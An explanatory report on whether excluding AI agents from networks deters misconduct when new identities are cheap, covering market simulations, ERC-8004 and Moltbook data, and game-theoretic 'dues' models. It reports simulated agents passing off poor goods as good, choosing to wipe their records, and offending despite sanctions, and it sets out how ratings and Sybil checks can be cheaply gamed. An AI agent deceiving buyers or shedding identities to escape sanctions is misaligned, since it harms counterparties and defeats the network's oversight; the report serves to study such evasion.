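# Can banning AI agents enforce norms when new identities are cheap?

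## What is exclusion, and when can it deter misconduct?

Exclusion means removing a participant from a network, or cutting off its access, as a penalty for breaking a rule. Marketplaces, forums and professional bodies have long used it on people. Networks in which AI agents trade, post messages and call one another's tools now use it too, and it is often their heaviest penalty because software can't be imprisoned. The penalty is weaker when an excluded participant can return under another name, as it sometimes may.

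Suppose an agent sells goods on an open online marketplace. It advertises a low-quality product as a good one, buyers complain, and the marketplace closes its account. That afternoon, the person who runs the agent opens a second account and connects the same agent to it, with the same model, instructions and sales technique. The new account has no complaints on its record.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market that allows this escape route. Ten selling agents and ten buying agents, all running on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality item costs the seller $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. Buyers cannot see the quality before they pay, so a seller makes $6 by passing off a low-quality item as a high-quality one, against $4 by selling a high-quality item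 honestly. Buyers then leave ratings, but from a set round onwards a seller can call a function that wipes its record. When the researchers told sellers that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews and asked whether they would reset their identity, an average of 63.4% chose to. This is the same manoeuvre as in the marketplace above, although these sellers faced bad reviews rather than a ban, and they were stating a choice between two options in an interview question.

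### Agents, operators and identities

In this report, an agent is a software system built on an AI model that acts in a network with some autonomy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a repeated cycle in which it plans, acts through whatever tools it has and observes the result. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does.

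An identity is the account, key, token or name by which others in the network know an agent. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) designs a shared knowledge base for AI agents in which an agent's identity is only an API key, the string of characters a program presents when it connects to a service. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes such a protocol identity from an economic identity. Its example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The standard gives each agent a lasting token to which clients can attach public feedback, but it does not establish who profits from the agent.

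One operator may hold many identities. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety agents per person.

Networks differ in their entry requirements. An open ecosystem lets agents join without prior approval or a proven link to a real person or company. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a market that an agent could enter only after its owner had bound the agent's cryptographic key to a verified legal identity. The market would rapidly block agents that breach trust. Blocking is a much stronger sanction in such a market because it can extend to the agent's owner.

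Norms are constraints on acceptable behaviour, such as "do not post deceptive product claims". Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, treat a norm as a test on the transcript of an agent's actions, which returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it did not. An enforcement mechanism determines how violations are discovered and what penalty follows. In their simulations, the penalty is removal, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Removed agents cannot return, so the simulations test whether a network removes the right agents, but not whether it can keep them out.

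### The forms exclusion takes

A network can exclude an agent in several ways. A marketplace or tool registry can delist it so that newcomers no longer find it, though anyone who already has its address may still be able to reach it. A platform can close its account. The body that issued the agent's key or credential can revoke that key or credential, and every service that checks it will then refuse the agent, as long as the service learns of the revocation. Reid and colleagues point out that open networks have no reliable way to broadcast a revocation, because no central provider is in touch with everyone who might check the credential. Current decentralised systems cope by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. Several networks may also share a blocklist, so that an agent that commits an offence in one is shut out of the others.

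When nobody has the authority to remove an offender, members can refuse to deal with them. *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006) simulated this kind of ostracism among software agents. The ostracism was not always complete, but the number of victims fell substantially.

Exclusion also comes in degrees. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a soft form that leaves the agent running but confines it to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, a hard form that removes it for a fixed period, and permanent debarment. A platform may also withdraw only the right to call certain tools. Johnson's protocol starts with warnings and escalates through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban. This gradual escalation spares agents that merely malfunction, but it probably has a drawback in open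 networks, since a dishonest operator can treat each step as notice to get a new identity ready.

All these penalties respond to something a particular agent did. A class ban instead blocks a whole category, such as every agent that runs on a certain model or connects from a certain hosting company, regardless of what each agent has done. It can keep harm out, but it gives members of the class no reason to behave, because they will be blocked whether or not they cheat. It also inevitably causes false removals, the exclusion of agents that broke no norm. A class ban is harder to evade than an individual ban, since the operator has to disguise what the agent is rather than just change its name.

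### Coming back, and being many at once

Re-entry, which the research literature calls whitewashing, means returning under a new identity after misconduct or a ban. People did it before software agents could. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) retell a 1998 report about a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with an invented history. After the group expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group also found her out and banished her, and she joined another.

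It can be hard to say when a banned AI agent has returned. Idowu and colleagues imagine a network that sanctions "Model A", after which the developer changes 1% of its parameters and deploys "Model A.1" with a fresh reputation. They consider it an open question how much a sanctioned agent must change to become a new entity. This question matters less for deterrence, because the penalty fails if the same operator keeps collecting the proceeds, however much the software has changed.

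In a Sybil attack, one operator uses many identities at once to gain influence or escape limits. Such an attack can create a false good record, whereas re-entry sheds a bad one. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a malicious agent controls identities A, B, C and D. It uses the first three to report good dealings with D, so a stranger who looks up D finds a well-reviewed trader.

Starting again under a new identity and running many identities at once both depend on identities being easy to create, and the literature sometimes conflates them. Reid and colleagues themselves elsewhere count escape from a bad reputation among the uses of Sybil attacks. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do little about the other. Distrusting newcomers makes it harder for a cheat to start again, but it does less against an operator who got a dozen spare accounts through probation before cheating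 with the first.

### What a ban can do

The prospect of a ban can deter agents from cheating. A ban can incapacitate an agent, because an agent removed from the network can no longer do harm there. It can also signal to everyone else that the network's rule will be enforced.

Johnson doubts that deterrence alone is enough when the offender is an AI agent. Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. Deterrence must then work on the operator, who does remember, and if the operator ignores the sanction, it only contains the damage. This argument is about the protocol's design, and Johnson's simulation never exercised the sanctions.

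*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) gives the doubt some support. It uses a simulated town of agents, all running on the model Grok, to compare prevention, in which the system refuses a harmful act before it takes effect, with deterrence, in which the system punishes the act afterwards. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other agents may have been more responsive. In four of five matched comparisons, there were fewer crimes when a shared record could prove a report than when reports relied on witnesses, and the researchers report that the reduction came from the other agents. The evidence is limited to one model and one dominant offender, whose prompt steered it toward crime, and the researchers had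 designed the protocol they were testing.

If an agent does not respond to penalties, the network can only contain it, and containment lasts only until the operator registers again under a new identity. Re-entry also weakens the signal to others, since a trader who sees a recently banned cheat back in business learns that the rule has no force.

### The deterrence condition

Whether a ban deters an operator who does weigh consequences comes down to a short calculation. Suppose the operator's agent has behaved so far and now has one chance to cheat. Honest conduct preserves V_old, the future value of the present identity. Cheating brings an extra gain g at once. With probability 1 − p the network fails to catch and ban the agent, and the operator keeps V_old. With probability p the operator loses the identity, pays a cost c to re-enter, and continues with a fresh identity whose future is worth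 V_new. Cheating is therefore worth

g + (1 − p) × V_old + p × (V_new − c).

Honesty is worth V_old. It is at least as good a choice when

**g ≤ p × (V_old − V_new + c).**

The bracketed term is the operator's loss from the ban. It equals the value of the old identity minus the value of its replacement, plus the price of the replacement. If the operator cannot return, or if a new identity costs more than it is worth, the loss is V_old.

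In an example that later sections will reuse, an agent earns 10 a round and its operator has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that income one round away is worth nine-tenths as much as the same income today. The future rounds are then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90 today. Cheating brings in 50, and the network catches and bans a cheat with probability 0.8. If the ban is permanent, the operator's expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is more than the 50 gained, so the ban deters cheating.

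If the operator can buy a new identity for 1 and the market treats it exactly like the old one, V_old and V_new cancel. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is too small for the ban to deter misconduct.

Better detection cannot solve this problem, because a network that caught every cheat would still impose a loss of only 1. Under a permanent ban, any p above about 0.56 would be enough. At p = 0.8, the bracketed term must reach 62.5. This requires either a re-entry cost of 62.5 or, if re-entry still costs 1, a fresh identity worth no more than 28.5. Networks can lower V_new by imposing dues, which are the worse treatment that newcomers accept until they have built a record. They can also increase the loss by requiring a stake, a deposit that a cheat forfeits.

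The calculation overstates the ban's deterrent effect because it assumes the operator cheats only once. An operator who can restart for 1 has no reason to stop after the first time. Cheating in every round would earn an average of 10 + 50 − 0.8 = 59.2 per round, compared with 10 for honest trade, for as long as buyers kept coming.

Friedman and Resnick find the same reversal in a repeated game where strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the other with −1. When names are fixed, one round of punishment can sustain full cooperation. The defector gains an extra 1 today but gets −1 in the next round instead of the 1 that a player in good standing would get, a loss of 2. If a fraction α of the players leaves after each round, the defector stays to be punished with probability 1 − α. The expected loss is therefore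 2(1 − α), which is enough to deter defection as long as α is at most one half. Once players can freely change their names, the defector returns as a newcomer, everyone cooperates with it, and it loses nothing.

The chance of staying in the game, 1 − α, acts as a discount factor here. An operator who expects to leave soon has little to lose from a ban, even if re-entry is impossible. With a discount factor of 0.5, the future rounds in the running example are worth 10, and a permanent ban means an expected loss of 8, compared with a gain of 50 from misconduct. When Lei and colleagues asked their selling agents to imagine that the market was about to close for good, all of them said they would switch to low quality.

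The running example also holds g fixed, which makes reputation look more effective as a deterrent. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a good and well-established record attracts more business. That makes the identity more valuable to keep, but it also gives the agent access to more of other people's money, so V_old and g rise together and the most trusted agent need not be the safest. Their cost of re-entry is broader than c because it can include the work of winning customers back. Here that work already lowers V_new, so including it in c would count it twice.

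The condition describes which choice is more profitable, but AI agents do not reliably make that choice. In the version of Lei and colleagues' market that relied on ratings alone, selling poor goods as good ones was the most profitable move in every round, yet only about 46 of 357 transactions per run were counterfeit. The main offender in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town made the opposite error and kept offending despite repeated sanctions. The condition is a better guide to the behaviour of operators, who choose the model, write the instructions and decide whether to register a banned agent again.

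## How cheaply can an AI agent return under a new identity?

A banned operator who returns under a new identity pays a re-entry cost, c, and gets an identity worth V_new. Records from two open networks in 2026 allow rough estimates of both. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, writes every registration and rating to a public blockchain. Moltbook, a social network for agents, accidentally exposed its database. On both networks, re-entry cost almost nothing, and a newcomer looked much like most existing agents.

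### What an ERC-8004 registration proves

People at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to a developer guide (Singh 2026). The standard defines three registries, each a blockchain program that anyone can call.

An operator first calls the identity registry's registration function from a blockchain wallet and pays the network's transaction fee. The registry creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to that wallet. The token points to a registration file stored elsewhere, which gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. The operator can leave the pointer empty, fill it in later or swap the file at any time.

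Clients then rate the agent through the reputation registry. A rating is a number with two free-form tags describing what it measures, and the client may add a link to evidence such as a proof of payment. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's own owner or authorised operator but accepts them from any other wallet, even if its holder never dealt with the agent. Clients can revoke a rating, but the record stays visible. The registry stores no overall score, but anyone can request an average over the reviewers and tags they choose.

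The validation registry is meant to supply stronger evidence. An agent's owner asks a validator to check a piece of work, for instance by rerunning it, and the validator posts a result between 0 and 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found no working deployment of this registry, so agents on those blockchains had only names and ratings.

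Registration under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, proves that the holder of a certain wallet created a certain token and linked it to a certain file. According to its text, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. A token also doesn't show whether the software behind it has changed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities, while agents can replace their code or forge an identity. They propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity. ERC-8004 leaves out the user and the code. Its tokens are also transferable, so an operator with a ruined record could buy a well-reviewed token from someone else.

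The standard has no way to ban an agent. According to Xiong and colleagues, one advantage of a blockchain is that no gatekeeper can revoke an agent or rewrite its history. A marketplace that reads the registry can refuse to list an agent's token, but the token remains, and its owner can register another within minutes. The owner can also switch blockchains, because each one keeps its own ratings and the links between an agent's registrations are self-declared. Only 629 of the 173,473 registered agents declared a presence on more than one main network. Among the 159 with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated.

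Entry became easier as the standard developed. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to publish its details at a web domain, but left users to check whether the domain belonged to the agent. A later draft let operators register without any file, but a client still needed the agent's signed permission to leave a rating. The deployed version dropped that requirement too.

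### What operators have registered

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median fee for posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
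| Rated agents left with no rating once flagged ones go | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

These figures come from Xiong and colleagues and run to 13 May 2026. Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of tokens never received a registration file, compared with 37% on Base. Even the small shares in the second row probably overstate the number of working agents, because the classification checks only that the file is retrievable and valid and that it lists a service. It does not establish that the service answers, although the paper's abstract calls these service endpoints "live".

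A dishonest operator could register a stock of empty tokens now, let them age, and use one after a ban. There is little sign of this so far. Few owners who left a token empty at registration filled it in later, and of those who did, more than nine in ten on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain did so within a day.

The ownership figures don't reliably show how many agents each operator controls. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the largest batch held 182. This shows how little effort a second identity takes, but a wallet that receives thousands of tokens need not belong to one operator with thousands of agents. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looks widely spread, yet a single stock description of a trading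 agent covers 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain. The blockchain doesn't show whether the template's author used a fresh wallet for each agent or thousands of people used the same tool.

### The price of a good record

A new token starts without ratings, and in a healthy market that would make V_new lower than V_old. On ERC-8004 the operator can buy the missing ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m. One more rating of value v moves the average to (nm + v)/(n + 1), so an attacker who wants the average to be t submits

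v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The registry accepts a rating value v as large as 10^38 in either direction, so a single rating can swamp an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. For the median agent, one rating could lift the average past 90 out of 100. Posting a rating costs the attacker one transaction fee, between about 0.25 and 5.5 cents depending on the blockchain. Registering a new identity token probably costs more because it writes more data, but the standard requires no deposit and no proof of who is registering. Some platforms also register tokens for their users.

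Suppose the sums in the running example are dollars, and buyers trust any agent with a hundred good ratings. On Base, an operator could buy those ratings for 27 cents, plus the price of registration. V_new would then equal V_old, and a ban would cost the operator far less than the $62.50 needed for deterrence. Buyers would have to require more than 23,000 ratings before the ratings alone cost the operator that much.

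This calculation uses the raw average, despite the standard's warning that unfiltered averages invite Sybil attacks. The standard's summary function requires a list of reviewers, and a client that counts only reviewers it already trusts is safe from a stranger's crafted number. Such a list is hard to get because the services that were supposed to rate reviewers had not appeared by the time of the study. Helixa, a service on Base, computes its own score instead of using the raw average, but that protects only the people who use Helixa.

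The identities are also worth little at present. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. Those sums leave out payments made through escrow, so the true values are higher. Still, if an agent expected to earn amounts on that scale, even a ban it could not evade would deter it only from very small frauds.

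### How the Sybil flagging works, and how it can err

A new wallet needs money before it can do anything, so Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the address that first sent it funds. If A first funded B and B first funded C, they placed B and C in one family with A at its root. They applied this rule across blockchains and flagged reviewers who shared a root. They did not count smart contracts as funders, because many unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

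Cryptocurrency exchanges create the same problem. An exchange may pay thousands of customers from one wallet, and this method treats that wallet like a private individual's. The researchers describe no step that excludes exchange wallets, and because the rule follows chains of funding, one exchange at the root could join many strangers into a single family. The method would also flag a company that runs several honest monitoring programs from one treasury. It misses operators who fund every wallet from a different source, and some who use a smart contract. By tracing transactions separately, the researchers found one operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 wallets were never active again.

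The behaviour of the flagged families suggests that the method mostly finds reviewers who aren't independent. On BNB Smart Chain, which had only 76 reviewers, one family of 20 wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on the chain, and nearly three in four of its ratings were exactly 70. But that is an odd way to promote an agent. If operators had mainly been praising their own agents, removing the flagged ratings should lower scores. It does on Ethereum, by a median of 7 points among agents that keep some other rating, but on BNB Smart Chain and Base scores rise, by 10.3 and 9 points. Much of the flagged activity may be bulk automated scoring of other people's agents, so the flagged share is a poor measure of how many cheats are laundering their records.

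Payment records provide evidence against the ratings that doesn't depend on funding families. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there accept, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. A separate analysis on Ethereum's research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found that agents rarely gave each other feedback.

About 95% of registered agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain have no ratings, so an operator who returns after a ban with a blank record raises no suspicion. On Base, more than half of registered agents have at least one rating, but only about 6% do if flagged ratings are discarded. These figures somewhat overstate how easily a newcomer blends in, because many of the unrated tokens are empty and don't compete with other agents. Among the agents on Base that declare a service, more than half have ratings,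 though flagged reviewers supplied all the ratings for most of those rated agents.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook charged no transaction fee. It also had no limit on the rate of registration, so a short program could create millions of agents. At the end of January 2026, days after the site opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* divided the 1.5 million agents that the site advertised by the roughly 17,000 people in its table of owners to get a ratio of nearly ninety agents per person.

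Fortune (2026) reported that one of the researchers, Gal Nagli of Wiz, had directed an AI agent to register a million users on Moltbook. If the 1.5 million agents included all of those, the rest would come to about thirty per owner, and the well-known ratio of agents to owners would largely be a result of his demonstration.

The ratio also divides one uncertain number by another. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human operator as optional, so some of the 1.5 million may have had no listed owner and could have belonged to anybody. Each entry in the owners' table is an account with an email address and a handle on X, and one person can hold several. Most registered agents were inactive. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found 20,894 agents with at least one post when about 1.6 million were registered. *The Platform Is Mostly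 Not a Platform* (2026), which followed the site until 29 March, encountered 175,036 distinct agents. The ratio also doesn't measure how many identities replaced banned ones. The disclosure does establish that c was practically zero in the site's first week.

An owner who wanted to claim an agent had to post a message on X naming it. This was a small hurdle, since one account could control hundreds of agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also describes people who ran spam campaigns by bypassing the checks meant to confirm that an account belonged to an agent.

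After the breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) had sorted agents by how regularly they posted, on the theory that an agent left to run by itself posts on a fixed schedule and human prompting disrupts it. Of the agents that had looked autonomous, 75.4% did not reappear in the period studied. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Moltbook did not cancel the tokens as a punishment, and many owners may have just lost interest in a novelty. Still, a free manual step seems to have kept out many agents whose operators weren't paying attention. It would do much less to stop an operator who wanted to continue a fraud.

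### What a restarted agent keeps

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that adds tools and memory. All three can be stored outside the network that bans the agent. On Moltbook, an agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which its operator could edit or copy.

| | Usual location | After a ban and a new registration |
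|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider or operator's computer | Kept, unless the provider also cuts the operator off |
| Instructions and persona | Operator's files | Kept |
| Memory | Operator's files or database | Kept, apart from records stored only on the network |
| Code and tools | Operator's computer or cloud account | Kept |
| Funds | Operator's wallet | Kept, apart from money in escrow or at stake |
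| Name or token | Network | Lost |
| Ratings | Network | Lost, though sometimes cheap to fake |
| Age of account | Network | Lost, unless the operator has an old spare |
| Contacts | Network and the agent's memory | Followers lost, known addresses kept |

An agent that returns under a new identity loses its reputation but can do each job as well as before. V_new is therefore lower than V_old only to the extent that customers prefer a familiar name or a long record, and they have little reason to where records are as thin as on ERC-8004. Moving money from the old wallet to the new one on a public blockchain leaves a trail, so an operator who wants to hide the link has to find another source of funds.

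Like an AI agent, a person who opens a new account keeps their skills and loses their ratings. But the woman in Friedman and Resnick's story had to spend her own time winning over each support group, in something like her own voice, and she could not forget that the last group had thrown her out. An agent's operator can rewrite the persona file so that the agent sounds like somebody else, and can either delete the memory of the ban or keep it and add a note on what gave the agent away.

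Copying makes the larger difference because an operator can run ten copies of an agent at once, paying only for the computing, while a person with ten accounts has to divide one working day among them. One copy can cheat while another builds up customers and a history under a different name.

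## How much cooperation can survive when identities are free?

When new identities are free, c drops out of the deterrence condition, and a ban hurts only if a new identity is worth less than an old one. Long before AI agents existed, game theorists found that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation this way if established members treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones.

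### Punishment by strangers

Two traders who deal with each other every week can keep each other honest, because one who cheats today loses next week's business. In a large market the victim may never meet the cheat again, so someone else has to punish the cheat. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) analysed two ways a community of strangers can do this.

The first method works without names, since each player knows only what has happened to them personally. A player who is cheated starts cheating everyone they meet, their victims do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the original offender. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky call these contagion strategies. A cheat can't escape by changing names, because the punishment falls on everybody. For the same reason, a single mistake can ruin cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick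 cite a proof that an anonymous community of this kind sustains no cooperation once it is large enough for somebody to make a mistake in every round.

In the second, each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it by a fixed rule. Players who cheat get a bad label, which leads even strangers to punish them. Kandori proved that labels allow a community to reach any outcome that benefits all its members. Only the offender is punished, so a mistake does limited damage.

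But the label has to stay attached to the player, and an operator who registers again replaces a bad label with a blank one. The community's remaining option is to put players with blank labels at a disadvantage.

### The dues-paying equilibrium

Friedman and Resnick asked how unpleasant starting over under a new name has to be for cooperation to survive. In their random-matching game, a player earns 1 when both players cooperate, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 when both defect. After each round, a fraction α of players leave and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average but doesn't know in advance which round will be the last. Players can look up the full history of any name, but changing names is free, and nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old player with a new name.

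Players could cooperate fully without mistreating newcomers if everyone defected forever as soon as anyone defected. A cheat would then gain nothing by changing names. But, as with contagion, a single mistake would end cooperation. Friedman and Resnick suppose that with a small probability ε a player does the opposite of what they intended, and that players lose their names by accident equally often. In a market of 10,000 players with an error rate of 0.1%, about ten players would slip in every round, so cooperation would end almost at once. Punishing for a few rounds and then forgiving fails too, because new mistakes would keep restarting the punishment.

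When names are fixed, mistakes lower payoffs only slightly because players can punish the individual who defected. The average payoff stays above 1 − 2ε, compared with 1 for perfect cooperation.

When names are free, players can use a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Veterans in good standing cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran defects in a fraction q of rounds, chosen by a public random signal. A newcomer who puts up with this counts as a veteran from the next round. If a player breaks the convention, everybody defects against their old name, so they take a new one and pay the dues again.

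The right q makes cheating just unprofitable. The following calculation ignores mistakes and treats the population as very large. A veteran who cheats gains 1 today. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still in the game next round, as a newcomer. If dues apply in that round, the cheat will probably meet a veteran and get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer and earns 1, whereas a veteran would have collected dues and earned 2, so the loss is 1. The expected loss is therefore

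(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q,

which equals the gain of 1 when q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so α is 0.1. Veterans must then defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer can expect to earn −0.05 in the first round, and a veteran 1.06. The difference is 1.11. A cheat has a 0.9 chance of staying long enough to lose that amount, so the expected loss is 1.

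The community also loses something, because a defection against a cooperator cuts the pair's combined earnings from 2 to 1. In any round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are veterans facing a newcomer, and a fraction q of them defect. Multiplying the two gives α/(2 − α), so the average payoff is

**V = 1 − α/(2 − α).**

At α = 0.1, the community loses about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation. The loss is 1% if players stay for fifty rounds on average and 14% if they stay for four. Over a lifetime, each player gives up a little more than half the payoff from one cooperative round, since players who pay dues as newcomers later collect them from others. The loss from free names is thus modest in a stable community and larger where members come and go quickly. Once turnover passes about 38% a round, the required q exceeds 1, so a single round of dues can't deter cheating even if veterans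 defect against every newcomer.

### Why no other convention does much better

Dues punish true newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick prove that imposing them more selectively gains almost nothing. Players could, for example, waive dues after any round in which nobody defected, or raise them when many veterans defected. But for any turnover below 30% and any target average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches the target if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that many mistakes still happen in each round.

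In the proof, players sometimes defect by accident, so the number of defections varies from round to round, and one deliberate defection hardly changes the odds of any particular total. The community therefore can't make its treatment of the next round's newcomers depend much on whether one particular player cheated. It could single out a few players whose misconduct sets off a large reaction, but only a tiny fraction of players can have that effect. Nearly every cheat who returns under a new name can thus expect about what an average newcomer gets. Players stay honest only if veterans do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

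Letting veterans defect against newcomers, as a form of dues, creates the necessary gap with the fewest defections. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, and both changes widen the gap. Defections between newcomers destroy just as much value without making veterans better off, and defections between veterans shrink the gap. Friedman and Resnick conclude that slow starts, in which newcomers trade only for small stakes until they have a record, are less efficient than dues because nobody gains what the newcomer gives up.

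The game favours reputation in some respects, since the record of past behaviour is complete and can't be faked, and all players face the same payoffs. If payoffs differ, the best level of dues may drive away some honest players and still be too low to stop those who gain most from cheating. To avoid mistreating newcomers, Friedman and Resnick suggest charging an entry fee or using names that their holders can't replace.

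### Dues in the running example

Outside the game, dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers who accepted lower prices. When people traded Magic: The Gathering cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

In the running example, an agent earns 10 a round, its operator can gain 50 by cheating, the network bans a cheat with probability 0.8, and a new identity costs 1. Suppose buyers refuse to deal with any agent during its first k rounds. The new identity's income then starts k rounds late, so its value falls from 90 to 90 × 0.9^k. A ban deters cheating when

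0.8 × (90 − 90 × 0.9^k + 1) ≥ 50.

With ten rounds of dues, a fresh identity is worth 31.4 and the expected loss from cheating is 47.7, which is slightly too little to deter cheating. With eleven rounds, a fresh identity is worth 28.2 and the expected loss rises to 50.2, which is enough.

Eleven rounds of dues also deter an operator who plans to cheat repeatedly. Without dues, cheating at every opportunity brought in almost six times as much as honest trade. If the operator had to serve the dues after each ban, the same plan would yield a future income worth 89.7, just below the 90 from staying honest.

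An honest newcomer serves the same eleven rounds. This lowers the starting value of the business from 90 to 28.2, a loss of about 62 for each honest newcomer. An operator who had to spend 40 to build a good agent would have joined if there were no dues, but will now stay away. The loss is much larger than in Friedman and Resnick's game because cheating earns the equivalent of five extra rounds of cooperation here, compared with one in their game.

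Better detection shortens the dues, as the same formula shows:

| Chance of catching and banning a cheat | Rounds of dues needed | Cost to each honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 51 |
| 80% | 11 | 62 |
| 60% | 24 | 83 |
| 50% | No number is enough | – |

Better detection achieved almost nothing without dues, but once newcomers pay them, raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% saves each honest entrant about 21. At a 50% detection rate, the operator would lose only 45 on average even if the ban were permanent, which is too little to deter violations however newcomers are treated.

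If the agent sits idle for eleven rounds, its lost trade may benefit nobody. If buyers instead trade with it at a discount, they gain much of what it loses. The newcomer can lose just as much either way, but discounted trade wastes less, in line with Friedman and Resnick's point about slow starts.

### Newcomers in file-sharing networks

Peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella faced this problem in the early 2000s. Users downloaded files from one another's computers, nobody was in charge, and a new identity was free. Many took files without offering any. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* cites measurements in which about 70% of Gnutella users shared nothing in 2000 and 85% in 2005.

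*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in generosity. Each user contributes if their generosity exceeds the burden of contributing, which rises as fewer others contribute. When average generosity is too low, the system needs intervention to survive. One remedy is to give free-riders slower or poorer service, but they can leave and rejoin under a new identity, so the network has to impose the penalty on all newcomers. In the model, this degrades performance significantly only when turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick's formula has the same property, although the two models describe the motives for cooperating quite differently.

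*The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) examines which strategies survive when successful ones spread through a population. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, loses to players who keep changing names unless a new identity is expensive enough. A strategy that judges players by how they treated others can defeat the name-changers, but only if it cooperates with strangers less than half the time. It keeps mistreating strangers after the name-changers have gone.

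*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) reports a more hopeful result. In its simulation, each peer asks for one file and receives one request per round. The peer that gets a file gains 7 and the peer that provides it loses 1, so full cooperation yields each peer 6 per round. Some peers always help, some never do, and others help those who have given a lot relative to what they have taken. Peers gradually switch to whichever strategy seems to gain the most.

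When peers relied only on their own memories, cooperation depended heavily on the size of the network. The average score settled at 3.7 in a run with 60 peers and fell to 0.5 in a run with 120, because peers seldom met anyone they knew. This drop is the practical reason to use Kandori's labels. Letting peers treat each stranger according to how recent strangers had behaved nearly eliminated whitewashing, without an entry fee or a central authority to hand out identities.

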